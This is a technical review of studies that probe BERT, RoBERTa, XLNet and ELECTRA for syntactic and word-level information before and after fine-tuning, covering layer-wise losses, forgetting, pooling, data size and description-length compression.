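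The distance probe has two common scores. Rank correlation measures whether the predicted distances are in the right order. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is stricter. It joins all the words of a sentence using the links with the smallest total predicted distance, then counts how many of the true links are among them. A slight error in the distances can replace one link with another, so UUAS can fall while the rank correlation barely changes. For depth, the equivalent strict score is how often the probe identifies the root.

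Merchant and colleagues trained a structural probe on each layer separately. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the scores above the pretrained model's from layer 5 upwards. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD lowered them only slightly, mainly in the last layer, and affected UUAS and root accuracy more than the rank correlations. The last layer may lose some syntax because it only has to support the classification or the choice of an answer span. Edge probes trained on the last layer alone showed a similar pattern.

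### Syntax in the course of fine-tuning

Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, dispute the view that fine-tuning is conservative. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks for three epochs, with five random seeds per task, and saved ten checkpoints per epoch. They then trained structural probes on layer 7 of every checkpoint, because Hewitt and Manning had found the most syntactic information there.

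Fine-tuning on dependency parsing or constituency parsing (dividing a sentence into nested phrases) raised the probe scores sharply in the early stages, and the gains lasted. The constituency parser only predicted a label for each word, and the labels together encoded the tree. Its probe scores rose much like those of the dependency parsers, so the tree can become easier to read out from layer 7 even when the output layer doesn't build one. The gain was largest when the parser and the probe were trained on the same collection of parsed sentences, which suggests that part of it reflects that collection's annotation conventions.

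Part-of-speech tagging is also a grammatical task, but fine-tuning on it had the opposite effect. All the probe scores fell, UUAS most clearly. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues point out that many English words have a strongly preferred part of speech, and that neighbouring words resolve most of the ambiguous cases, so a tagger may have little use for the full tree. The probe scores fell throughout fine-tuning, although the model learned most of the task early, reaching 95% tagging accuracy by the second saved version and 97% by the end. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning on tagging moves the clusters for different parts of speech further apart in layer 12, so it can apparently make parts of speech easier to distinguish while making syntactic trees harder to recover.

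Fine-tuning on each of the three semantic tasks lowered UUAS. The drop was small for MRPC and slightly steeper for SQuAD, while semantic role labelling lowered it by about 12 points almost immediately. The rank correlations for distance stayed stable on all three tasks.

The disagreement with Merchant and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. They did not fine-tune on part-of-speech tagging or semantic role labelling, the tasks that caused the most notable losses for Pérez-Mayos and colleagues. Both groups fine-tuned on parsing and SQuAD, and both found that syntax improved after parsing and declined modestly after SQuAD. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues describe syntax as mostly preserved after semantic tasks. The rank correlations support that description, but it overstates how much syntax survived semantic role labelling, after which layer 7 kept the rough layout of the tree but lost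 many of its links.

### Parts of speech and phrases, layer by layer

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer's word vectors, which can reveal losses that an all-layer probe would miss. They probed for part of speech and for chunks, the short, non-nested phrases that a sentence can be divided into. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six GLUE tasks: MNLI, SST-2, MRPC, RTE, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and STS-B (how similar two sentences are in meaning).

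Syntactic and word-level information generally remained fully intact until layer 9. Above that, probe accuracy dropped significantly after fine-tuning on SST-2 and QNLI, but less after STS-B, RTE and MRPC. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the decline began earlier, between layers 5 and 7. Probes for semantic tags, a set of 73 word-level categories of meaning, gave similar results. BERT's losses were mild compared with those in two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet.

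Durrani and colleagues infer that linguistic information matters more for STS-B, RTE and MRPC than for the other tasks. But these three tasks also have the smallest datasets, with fewer than 6,000 examples each, while the other three have at least 67,000. With identical settings for every task, the model would have received far fewer updates on the small datasets, so its upper layers may have kept more linguistic information just because they were trained less. RTE and MNLI are the same kind of task and should need similar linguistic information, but the upper layers kept more of it after fine-tuning on RTE, which supports this explanation.

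Another experiment helps explain why losses in the upper layers have little effect on probes of the whole model. Durrani and colleagues treated each of the 9,984 numbers that represent a word (768 in each of 13 layers, counting the embedding layer) as a neuron. They ranked the neurons by their weights in a probe, then trained new probes on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked neurons.

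| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Range after the six tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, top 5% | 96.0 | 95.8–96.0 |
| Part of speech, bottom 5% | 94.9 | 93.9–94.8 |
| Chunks, top 10% | 94.7 | 93.8–94.8 |
| Chunks, bottom 10% | 92.3 | 91.3–92.3 |

Even the lowest-ranked neurons were enough for fairly accurate predictions, before and after fine-tuning. The information is spread so redundantly across BERT that a probe can still read it elsewhere when a few layers lose it. Fine-tuning on MNLI produced the lowest score in every range. This fits the edge-probe results, where the largest loss from MNLI was 2.18, on constituents.

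Some of this accuracy may come from the probe memorising words. To estimate how much, Durrani and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on a control task, in which the correct labels have nothing to do with language. For part of speech, a probe with all 9,984 neurons was only about 14 percentage points more accurate on the real labels than on the control labels. With the top 5% of neurons, the difference was about 32 points. The stable scores for small sets of neurons are therefore better evidence that the information is still in BERT than equally stable scores for the full set.

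### Matching pairs in reading comprehension

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing vectors directly, without training a probe. They fine-tuned BERT-base on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages. For each test example, they chose two expressions that belong together, such as "rbc" in a question and "red blood cells" in the passage. They then calculated how often the question's expression was more similar to its match than to some other word from the passage. Chance would give 50%.

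In the first five layers, the pretrained and fine-tuned models performed almost identically on every test. For synonyms and abbreviations, they performed similarly in all 12 layers. Above layer 5, the fine-tuned model did better at matching pronouns with what they refer to, matching question words such as "when" with answers of the right type, and detecting where the answer begins and ends. (The test for boundaries was different, and used a score for each position in the text.)

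The gain in coreference seems to conflict with the edge-probe results, where coreference fell by 0.84 after fine-tuning on SQuAD. The difference may come from the choice of examples. Cai and colleagues tested only pronouns that were in the sentence containing the answer and referred to something mentioned in the question. The fine-tuned model may have become better at connecting questions with answers without improving at coreference in general. The passages were also in-domain, where fine-tuning changes the representations most.

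Cosine similarity mostly reflects the strongest signals in the two vectors, while a trained probe can pick out a weak signal and ignore the rest. Fine-tuning could therefore make the link between a pronoun and its referent more prominent without making it easier for a probe to detect. Cai and colleagues provide good evidence that fine-tuning emphasises task-relevant information from about layer 6 upwards, but weaker evidence that it adds linguistic information.

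### Sentence features in the [CLS] vector

Miaschi and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that BERT tends to lose linguistic information when fine-tuned. They tested ten versions of BERT-base, each fine-tuned to tell whether a sentence from an English essay was written by a native speaker of Italian or of one other language. They used the [CLS] vector from each layer to predict their 68 sentence features, and measured the correlation between predicted and true values.

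The average correlation fell after fine-tuning, especially in the higher layers. It fell most for languages closely related to Italian. The table shows how far the correlation fell in layer 12 for three features in the two most extreme cases.

| Feature | Korean or Italian | Spanish or Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Vocabulary richness | 0.075 | 0.20 |

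For the more distant languages, most of the losses were not statistically significant, but information about verb tense fell significantly for all ten languages. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that tense did little to help identify the writer's language because all the students had answered the same essay questions.

The ten datasets were similar in size, so the amount of data does not explain why Spanish caused larger losses than Korean. The difficulty of the task might explain it, since the model distinguished Korean from Italian writers with 86% accuracy, but Spanish from Italian writers with only 70%. Miaschi and colleagues propose that similar languages require more task-specific information, which displaces general linguistic information. Training may also change the model more when it keeps getting examples wrong.

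BERT may still contain the information despite these losses, because fine-tuning on a sentence task may change the [CLS] vector much more than the other vectors. The depth of the parse tree could become harder to predict from the [CLS] vector while the word vectors still encode the tree. Merchant and colleagues found something close to this after fine-tuning on MNLI. The structural probe's results on the word vectors changed little below the last layer.

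### What remains at each depth

The studies of word vectors can be combined into an approximate map. Empty cells mark layers for which they offer no direct evidence.

| Fine-tuning task | Layers 1–4 | Layers 5–8 | Layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Syntax about as decodable as before | Syntax more decodable from layer 5 | Syntax more decodable |
| Part-of-speech tagging | | Parse tree less decodable at layer 7 | |
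| Semantic role labelling | | Many links of the parse tree lost at layer 7 | |
| SQuAD and Natural Questions | Almost unchanged | Slight loss of syntax, stronger matching of questions and answers | Small loss of syntax in the last layer, stronger matching of questions and answers |
| MNLI | Parts of speech and phrases kept | Parts of speech and phrases start to decline, parse tree nearly unchanged | Further losses, including some of the parse tree in the last layer |
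| SST-2 and QNLI | Parts of speech and phrases kept | Parts of speech and phrases kept | Clear losses above layer 9 |
| STS-B, RTE and MRPC | Parts of speech and phrases kept | Parts of speech and phrases kept, slight loss of syntax after MRPC | Smaller losses |

Word-level and syntactic information can be read out most reliably from the lower layers of a fine-tuned BERT, and almost as reliably from layers 5–8 after most sentence-classification tasks. This evidence does not extend to every linguistic property, and some probes for word order lose far more performance than any of the probes described here. A task's effect is also hard to predict from its subject matter. Tagging and parsing are both grammatical tasks, but fine-tuning on them had opposite effects on the parse tree that could be read out from layer 7.

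## When a fall in probe accuracy means forgetting

Most probes of BERT lose little accuracy after fine-tuning, but one that tests whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have swapped places sometimes ends up barely better than guessing. Whether such a drop means that BERT has forgotten word order depends partly on how the probe works and partly on what counts as forgetting.

### Three senses of forgetting

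Forgetting can mean that a model performs worse on a task it could do before, or that a given probe can no longer decode some information from its representations. In the strictest sense, the information is gone only if retraining does not recover it.

Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, showed that a model can perform very poorly on a task even when the information needed for it is still decodable. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five text-classification datasets one after another, with a single output layer for all 33 labels. Earlier work had found that a model trained this way can end up with almost zero accuracy on the first dataset. Tao and colleagues then froze the model and trained a new linear output layer for each dataset. The average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order of the datasets, compared with 78.9% for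 a model trained on all five at once.

A linear classifier could also do fairly well on pretrained BERT, so Tao and colleagues probed the model before and after it trained on each dataset. They conclude that the model keeps most of what it learns. Labels from the same dataset stayed separate in the representations, but labels from different datasets came to overlap. The shared output layer could then confuse a news topic with a film rating, for example, even though a separate classifier could still tell the news topics apart.

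Testing whether information is recoverable takes more care, because retraining can teach a model new information as well as uncover what it already had. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by using invented biographies. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, then on questions about them, and finally on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 updates of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

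They then retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from facts the model had retained. Accuracy was nearly 100% when they retrained the model from its state after the 150 updates, and 96% when they retrained it from the end of the last stage. Zheng and colleagues call this recoverable loss of accuracy "spurious forgetting".

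This method is harder to apply to grammar because a model retrained on word order in some sentences can learn a general rule and apply it to the rest, whereas a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. For grammatical information, a more informative test compares how quickly retraining works on the fine-tuned model and on a model that never had the information.

### The effect of pooling

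In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found that the effect of fine-tuning can depend on which vectors the probe reads. (This is a different study from the one on failed fine-tuning runs, which shares two of its authors.) They trained linear probes on each layer of BERT-base for three tasks: detecting swapped neighbouring words, detecting a randomly replaced noun or verb, and detecting two clauses in reversed order. The probe read either the [CLS] vector or the average of all the token vectors, a choice known as pooling.

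The table shows how far fine-tuning changed the accuracy of the first two probes, in percentage points averaged over layers 7–12.

| Fine-tuning task | Word order, [CLS] | Word order, average | Replaced word, [CLS] | Replaced word, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +4.73 | +1.45 | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| SST-2 | −4.63 | −3.24 | −1.28 | −1.09 |
| SQuAD | −1.50 | −1.66 | −1.89 | −1.73 |
| RTE | −0.39 | −0.31 | +0.38 | +0.01 |

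Averaged over layers 0–6, none of these changes exceeded 1.02 points.

Fine-tuning on CoLA trains the model to recognise unacceptable sentences, so a better score on word order is expected. But the gain is more than two-thirds smaller when the probe reads the average of the word vectors instead of [CLS]. The fine-tuned [CLS] vector was also not significantly better than the average of the pretrained word vectors. Most of the information was therefore already in the pretrained word vectors, and fine-tuning seems mainly to have made it available in [CLS].

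This explanation fits the losses from fine-tuning on SST-2 less well, because about 70% of the loss on word order remains when the probe uses the average. Pooling made little difference for SQuAD, whose output layer uses every token, so fine-tuning on it does not especially favor collecting information in [CLS].

To see how information might reach the [CLS] vector, Mosbach and colleagues examined attention in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They measured how widely its equivalent of the [CLS] token spreads its attention, using the entropy

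H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. With four tokens, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 0.17.

When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA with a classifier that read the first token, attention entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. When the classifier read the average of the tokens instead, entropy changed little, and it fell in the last layer. A separate measure of the shift in attention also showed the largest change in layers 11 and 12 of the first-token model. This fits the idea that the first token starts to gather information from more of the sentence. The effect may be weaker in BERT, because RoBERTa's pretraining had no next-sentence task and so did less to train the first token to represent the whole sentence.

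### Reattaching the word-prediction layer

Mosbach and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models could still do what pretraining had taught them. They took BERT models fine-tuned on CoLA or SST-2, reattached the pretrained output layer that predicts masked words, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct word in the i-th of N predictions. A model that always divides its probability equally among 20 words, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 20.

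Perplexity rose during fine-tuning on both tasks, and more on SST-2, so the models had become worse at predicting words, their original task. The team then replaced the fine-tuned layers with pretrained ones, starting from the top, and found that the last layers caused the increase. The fine-tuned lower layers must therefore still produce most of the information that the pretrained upper layers use to predict words.

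The rise in perplexity could have occurred without any loss of linguistic information in the upper layers, because the pretrained output layer was fitted to the vectors as they were arranged before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only rotated all the vectors in layer 12, the output layer's predictions would be poor, but a newly trained linear probe could recover the same information as before.

A linear probe can also miss information that a sentence's vector contains. Suppose two numbers in the vector have the same sign if the word order is intact and opposite signs if two words have been swapped. Those two numbers are enough to tell whether the words were swapped, but no straight line separates the two groups of sentences, so a linear probe would fail where a small neural network could succeed. For this reason, Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removes linguistic information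 or only makes it inaccessible to a linear probe.

### The amount of fine-tuning data

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, found much larger losses. They fine-tuned BERT-base for five epochs on each of five GLUE tasks, using either the full training set or a sample of 7,000, 2,500 or 1,000 examples, and kept the version that did best on validation data. They then trained linear probes for word order and other sentence properties. The first row of the table gives the pretrained model's accuracy on word order, and the other rows show how much that accuracy changed after fine-tuning.

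| Fine-tuning data | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 53.60 | 75.93 | 82.39 | 83.23 |
| MNLI, all 393,000 | −2.01 | −7.94 | −17.31 | −19.52 |
| MNLI, 7,000 | −0.78 | −1.68 | −6.54 | −8.84 |
| MNLI, 1,000 | +0.51 | −0.83 | −1.52 | −3.14 |
| QQP, all 364,000 | +1.93 | −12.63 | −26.97 | −29.12 |
| QQP, 7,000 | +0.68 | −1.55 | −3.78 | −5.70 |
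| QQP, 1,000 | −0.26 | +0.60 | −2.46 | −3.00 |
| SST-2, all 67,000 | −0.74 | −2.26 | −3.81 | −5.77 |
| CoLA, all 8,500 | −0.49 | +1.78 | +6.78 | +6.22 |
| MRPC, all 3,600 | −1.08 | −0.53 | −1.94 | −3.87 |

Most of these figures come from single runs. When Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated some of the experiments, accuracy stayed within about one point.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so full QQP fine-tuning cut the probe's margin over chance on layer 12 from 33.23 points to 4.11, a loss of 88%. In the pretrained model, word order becomes easier to decode towards the top, but after QQP fine-tuning the probe is more accurate on layer 7, at 63.3%, than on layer 11 or 12. Accuracy on layer 2 barely changed, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning spares the lower layers, because the probe was only 3.6 points above chance there before fine-tuning and had little room to fall.

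A small fall in accuracy can remove most of a probe's lead over chance if its pretrained score was low. The replaced-word probe scored only 62.40 on layer 12 before fine-tuning, so when its accuracy fell by 10.45 points after full QQP, it lost 84% of its lead. The word-order probe lost only a slightly larger share, although its accuracy fell by 29.12 points. After full MNLI, the replaced-word probe lost 57% of its lead and the word-order probe lost 59%.

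Mehrafarin and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned on equal amounts of data encode similar linguistic knowledge, almost regardless of the task. Their evidence that the amount of data matters is strong, but they underestimate the effect of the task. Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples of CoLA raised the word-order score on layer 12 by 6.09 points, while the same number of MNLI examples lowered it by 8.84. Even all 67,000 examples of SST-2 lowered the score less than 7,000 examples of MNLI did.

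Models fine-tuned on less data also learned the task less well. Task accuracy was 83.2% with all of MNLI and 60.2% with 1,000 examples. For QQP, however, a small part of the data produced most of the gain in task accuracy. With 7,000 examples, the model reached 82.4%, and probe accuracy on word order fell by 5.70 points. The rest of the data raised task accuracy by about 8 points and lowered probe accuracy by another 23.

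### Diversity or repetition

A larger dataset gives the model more varied examples, but it also means more updates in each epoch. To separate these two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the full QQP and MNLI datasets for one epoch, and others on 7,000 or 2,500 examples for the same number of updates. Matching one epoch on MNLI takes about 56 passes through 7,000 examples, or about 157 passes through 2,500.

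| Word-order accuracy at layer 12 | Full dataset, one epoch | 7,000 examples, same number of updates | 2,500 examples, same number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 73.25 | 73.15 | 75.06 |
| MNLI | 65.82 | 67.30 | 67.39 |

The scores were similar whether the model saw hundreds of thousands of different examples or the same few thousand repeatedly, so the number of updates explains most of the effect of data size. This supports the view that Durrani and colleagues found smaller losses after fine-tuning on the smallest datasets because those models received fewer updates.

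Probe accuracy seems to fall earlier in fine-tuning on MNLI than on QQP. It fell by 17.41 points after one epoch of MNLI, most of the eventual 19.52, but by only 9.98 of the eventual 29.12 points after one epoch of QQP. Mehrafarin and colleagues chose the models that did best on validation data, which could explain part of this difference. The MNLI model may have come from an early epoch, in which case it had received far fewer updates than the QQP model.

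### Recovery after a second task

Mehrafarin and colleagues next asked whether fine-tuning on a second task could undo the changes made by the first. They trained models on pairs of tasks in sequence, sometimes returning to the first task at the end, and probed the resulting models.

With CoLA and SST-2, the last task largely determined the probe scores. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 and then CoLA scored much like one fine-tuned on CoLA alone. With MRPC and QQP, the result depended on QQP, whose dataset is a hundred times larger. Fine-tuning on MRPC after QQP left the scores close to where they were after QQP. The team repeated the experiment with only 7,000 QQP examples to check whether dataset size was the reason. They conclude that a model can recover from fine-tuning if the next task has a comparable amount of data.

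"Recover" has a limited meaning here, because the comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the last task, not with the pretrained one. Sensitivity to word order also helps on CoLA, so the model may have learned word order afresh instead of recovering what it already had. MRPC's failure to reverse the effect of QQP does not prove permanent loss either, because MRPC is small and a model has little need to detect swapped words when deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A better test would retrain the QQP model on word order itself and compare its progress with that of a model with random weights.

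### Shared shifts and slow drift

Recent experiments with text-generating models help explain how a model can lose an ability without losing the information behind it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on biographies of two groups of invented people. Details such as home towns came from one list for group A and another for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from group B's list.

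Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, even though the model never saw group A again. After that, it slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift towards answers from group B's list, and this shift was common to the representations of all the group A facts. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact.

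They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts, and it stopped recalling some old ones. Removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored its recall of most of them, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

A shared shift would not lower the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe. Such a probe computes a score w·h + b from a representation h. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every representation, the score becomes w·h + w·c + b. Because w·c is the same for every input, training can cancel it by choosing a different b. Mehrafarin and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned model, so a shared shift cannot account for the losses they found. It could account for some of the increase in perplexity that Mosbach and colleagues measured, because their word-prediction layer stayed fixed.

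The drop in word-order accuracy may have more in common with the slow decline, which Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sentences that used the other half. For a long time, though, they could still interpret those rules in the input, and their representations of the rules hardly changed. Both this ability and the representations deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more updates.

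In the experiments, the time until the models stopped using the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until their representations deteriorated was proportional to 1/η². A weight travels a distance of roughly ηt in t updates if every update moves it in the same direction, but only about η√t if the directions are random. Covering a distance D therefore takes D/η updates in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Luo and colleagues infer that the slower process, the deterioration, results from accumulated noise in the updates. In support of this, a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the deterioration without affecting the faster process.

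Accumulated noise could explain why the number of updates mattered more for BERT than the variety of the examples. If noise does accumulate this way in BERT, lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00002 would allow about six times as many updates before the same damage. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the requirements of the task probably matter too. Fine-tuning on MNLI caused most of its damage in the first epoch, and fine-tuning on CoLA improved the word-order score, which random drift would not do.

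Luo and colleagues also came closer to testing for permanent loss. They trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before 100 updates, it had almost stopped producing French, but its representations deteriorated only later. The team measured this by how well the representations distinguished coherent French sentences from the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, a test that is itself sensitive to word order. If they reintroduced French before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered immediately, but afterwards it relearned French much less well. A low probe score on a fine-tuned BERT might likewise signal that relearning will be harder, but these experiments used a different kind of model.

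The losses may not always be in the upper layers. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) used probes and found forgetting mainly in the lower layers, while the upper layers showed signs of improvement on earlier material. However, the probes took their input from small added modules that rehearse what the model has already learned, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

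### The conflict with Merchant and colleagues

Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not lead to catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information. Their edge probes lost at most 2.18 points after fine-tuning on MNLI, while the word-order probe lost 19.52 points at layer 12. Four differences between the studies might explain the gap.

The number of updates probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Merchant and colleagues used the full MNLI dataset with the settings recommended for BERT, which means at least two epochs. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments, a single epoch lowered the word-order probe's accuracy by 17 points. Their learning rate was at the top of the recommended range, which may have contributed to the drop, but the amount of training was otherwise similar.

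A second difference is that the edge probe reads a mixture of layers, which can hide losses in the upper ones. Tenney and colleagues compared two versions of the probe on pretrained BERT-base, one that joined the embedding layer to the top layer and one that used a weighted mixture of all layers. The mixture scored higher on average (86.3 against 84.8), with larger gains for relations (82.0 against 78.3) and constituents (86.7 against 83.7). The middle layers evidently contain information that is harder to get from the top layer and the embeddings. But Merchant and colleagues found only small losses even when they probed the last layer alone or applied the structural probe to each layer, so the mixture is not the main reason the studies' results differ.

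The edge probe's two-layer network can also pick up information that a linear probe would miss. This difference could matter a lot for word order, and training a two-layer probe on layer 12 of the QQP model would show how much. It explains less about the other properties, because the structural probe applies only a linear map before measuring distances and still recovered most of the parse tree after MNLI.

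The most important difference is probably what the probes test for. The words that an edge probe receives are often enough to predict the label. Swapping two words doesn't change the words themselves, so detecting a swap depends entirely on what the layers have computed about their context. The probe for swaps must also classify the whole sentence without being given the position of any swap.

Pretraining encourages BERT to detect words that don't fit, because some of the tokens it must correct are random replacements. MNLI and QQP consist mostly of ordinary sentences and questions, so a model can do well on them without checking for swapped words. Such checks do help on CoLA, the only one of the five tasks that improved the word-order score at layer 12. The upper layers seem to lose sensitivity to errors in a sentence when the new task doesn't require it, while information about each word's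 role survives much better.

The findings are therefore compatible, but "no catastrophic forgetting" is too broad. It is accurate for the properties that Merchant and colleagues tested in the model as a whole, but not for word order in the upper layers after long fine-tuning on QQP or MNLI, at least when judged by whether a linear probe can decode it. None of these experiments shows that BERT has lost word order beyond recovery.

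## Whether other pretrained models show the same pattern

BERT seems to lose less linguistic information in fine-tuning than some similar models. BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA all lose the most in their upper layers, but RoBERTa and XLNet lose much more than BERT, and their losses start in lower layers. There is little evidence on newer text-generating models such as Llama and Qwen, and much of it concerns the fine-tuning task rather than linguistic information.

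### Four relatives of BERT

The base versions of these models all have 12 layers, like BERT-base.

- **RoBERTa** has the same structure as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer on about ten times as much text and dropped the next-sentence task.
- **XLNet** learns to predict the tokens of a text one at a time in a random order, so its input contains no mask symbols.
- **ELECTRA** learns to detect replaced tokens. A smaller model fills gaps in the text with plausible words, and ELECTRA predicts for every token whether it is the original.
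- **ALBERT** uses one set of weights for all its layers, and learns whether two passages are in the right order instead of whether they belong together.

Neither of the two main comparisons below probed ALBERT for linguistic information.

### Larger losses in RoBERTa and XLNet

Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same six GLUE tasks with identical settings. In BERT, most tasks left information about parts of speech and phrases intact up to layer 9. In the other two models, this information declined from about layer 5, and the drops in the upper layers were much larger, exceeding 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

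The lower layers of RoBERTa and XLNet kept nearly all of their linguistic information after fine-tuning. No layer of either fine-tuned model matched the pretrained model's accuracy, but the shortfall was less than 2%. A probe that could draw on all the layers would therefore give similar results for the three models.

The team also repeated the neuron experiment on these models. The table shows how accurately a probe could tag parts of speech using only the lowest-ranked 5% of neurons.

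| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After SST-2 (%) | After QNLI (%) | After RTE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| RoBERTa | 95.3 | 60.4 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| XLNet | 91.2 | 35.2 | 10.3 | 87.9 |

The highest-ranked 5% still gave at least 94.7% accuracy in every case. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes linguistic information less redundant in RoBERTa and XLNet and concentrates it in the models' lower layers.

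This result is not fully independent of the layer results. The lowest-ranked 5 per cent of neurons number 499, fewer than the 768 in a single layer. If fine-tuning removes information about parts of speech from one upper layer, that layer alone could supply all 499. Their accuracy would then fall sharply even if the information were as redundant as before in the rest of the model.

The amount of fine-tuning data probably matters too. XLNet's lowest-ranked neurons kept an accuracy of 78.8% to 88.1% after the three tasks with small datasets, but only 10.3% to 41.1% after the three with large ones. Size can't be the only factor, though, because MNLI has almost six times as many examples as SST-2, yet fine-tuning on it did less damage in both RoBERTa and XLNet.

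### The trouble with layer-mixing weights

Comparing models layer by layer requires a measure that means the same thing in each model. One candidate is the weight that an edge probe learns for each layer when it mixes them. Tenney and colleagues took a high weight as a sign that the layer contains more of the information being probed for, and several later studies did the same.

Fayyaz and colleagues object that the weights also depend on how long each layer's vectors are. Suppose two layers contain the same information, but their vectors have lengths of 2 and 20. A weight of 0.5 on the first layer adds a vector of length 1 to the mixture, and so does a weight of 0.05 on the second. The first layer may therefore need a weight ten times as high to contribute equally.

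In measurements of 500 tokens, vectors had similar lengths throughout BERT, but in XLNet the embedding layer's vectors were far shorter than those of the other layers. An earlier study had concluded from the layer weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but the embedding layer's high weight may only have compensated for its short vectors. This problem affects the "expected layers" of Tenney and colleagues less, because they are calculated from differences in probe scores.

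### Description length

Probing each layer separately avoids the problem with weights, and this works with an ordinary accuracy probe too. Fayyaz and colleagues chose description length because it also reflects how hard the information is to extract.

To find how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the vectors, they used this procedure:

1. Send the labels for a small first portion of the data without any prediction. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂(K) bits.
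2. Train a probe on that portion and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂(p) bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit and one predicted with probability 0.9 costs only 0.15.
3. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger portions.

The receiver can train the same probe at each step, so nothing else has to be sent. The total number of bits is the minimum description length, or MDL. Dividing the cost of sending all N labels without a probe by this total gives the compression:

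c = N · log₂(K) / MDL

For example, if there are eight possible labels, it takes 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 bits to encode the labels of 1,000 words without a probe. If a probe on one layer reduces this to 400 bits, the compression is 3,000 / 400 = 7.5. If a probe on another layer learns more slowly and needs 600 bits, the compression is 5. A probe that does no better than guessing evenly among the labels gives a compression of 1.

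The dependency task had about 204,000 training examples and 49 labels, so encoding each label took 5.61 bits without a probe. Pretrained BERT reached its highest compression, 15.25, at layer 8, which reduces this to about 0.37 bits per label.

Compression is harder to compare between properties than between layers, because a probe can save bits just by learning that some labels are more common than others, and how much it can save this way differs between properties. The embedding layer is therefore a useful baseline here too. For dependencies, BERT's embedding layer alone gave a compression of 5.99.

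### The models after MNLI

Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on MNLI for five epochs, with a classifier that took the average of the token vectors as input. They then probed every layer for five properties. The table shows the compression at layer 12 before and after fine-tuning.

| Property | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 11.06 → 9.76 | 7.26 → 3.08 | 13.62 → 11.98 |
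| Entities | 15.64 → 13.60 | 10.84 → 5.38 | 14.10 → 11.21 |
| Semantic roles | 11.46 → 10.58 | 8.40 → 4.60 | 12.47 → 11.32 |
| Coreference | 4.09 → 3.67 | 2.82 → 2.01 | 4.76 → 4.26 |
| Relations | 2.57 → 2.69 | 2.33 → 1.71 | 2.57 → 2.30 |

XLNet lost more than half its compression for dependencies, while BERT and ELECTRA each lost about 12%. XLNet's top layer ended up worse than its embedding layer on every property except relations. The embedding layer's compression for dependencies was 5.03.

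To summarise where the information is, Fayyaz and colleagues calculated a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by compression:

centre = Σ ℓ·c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ), with both sums running from layer 0 to layer 12.

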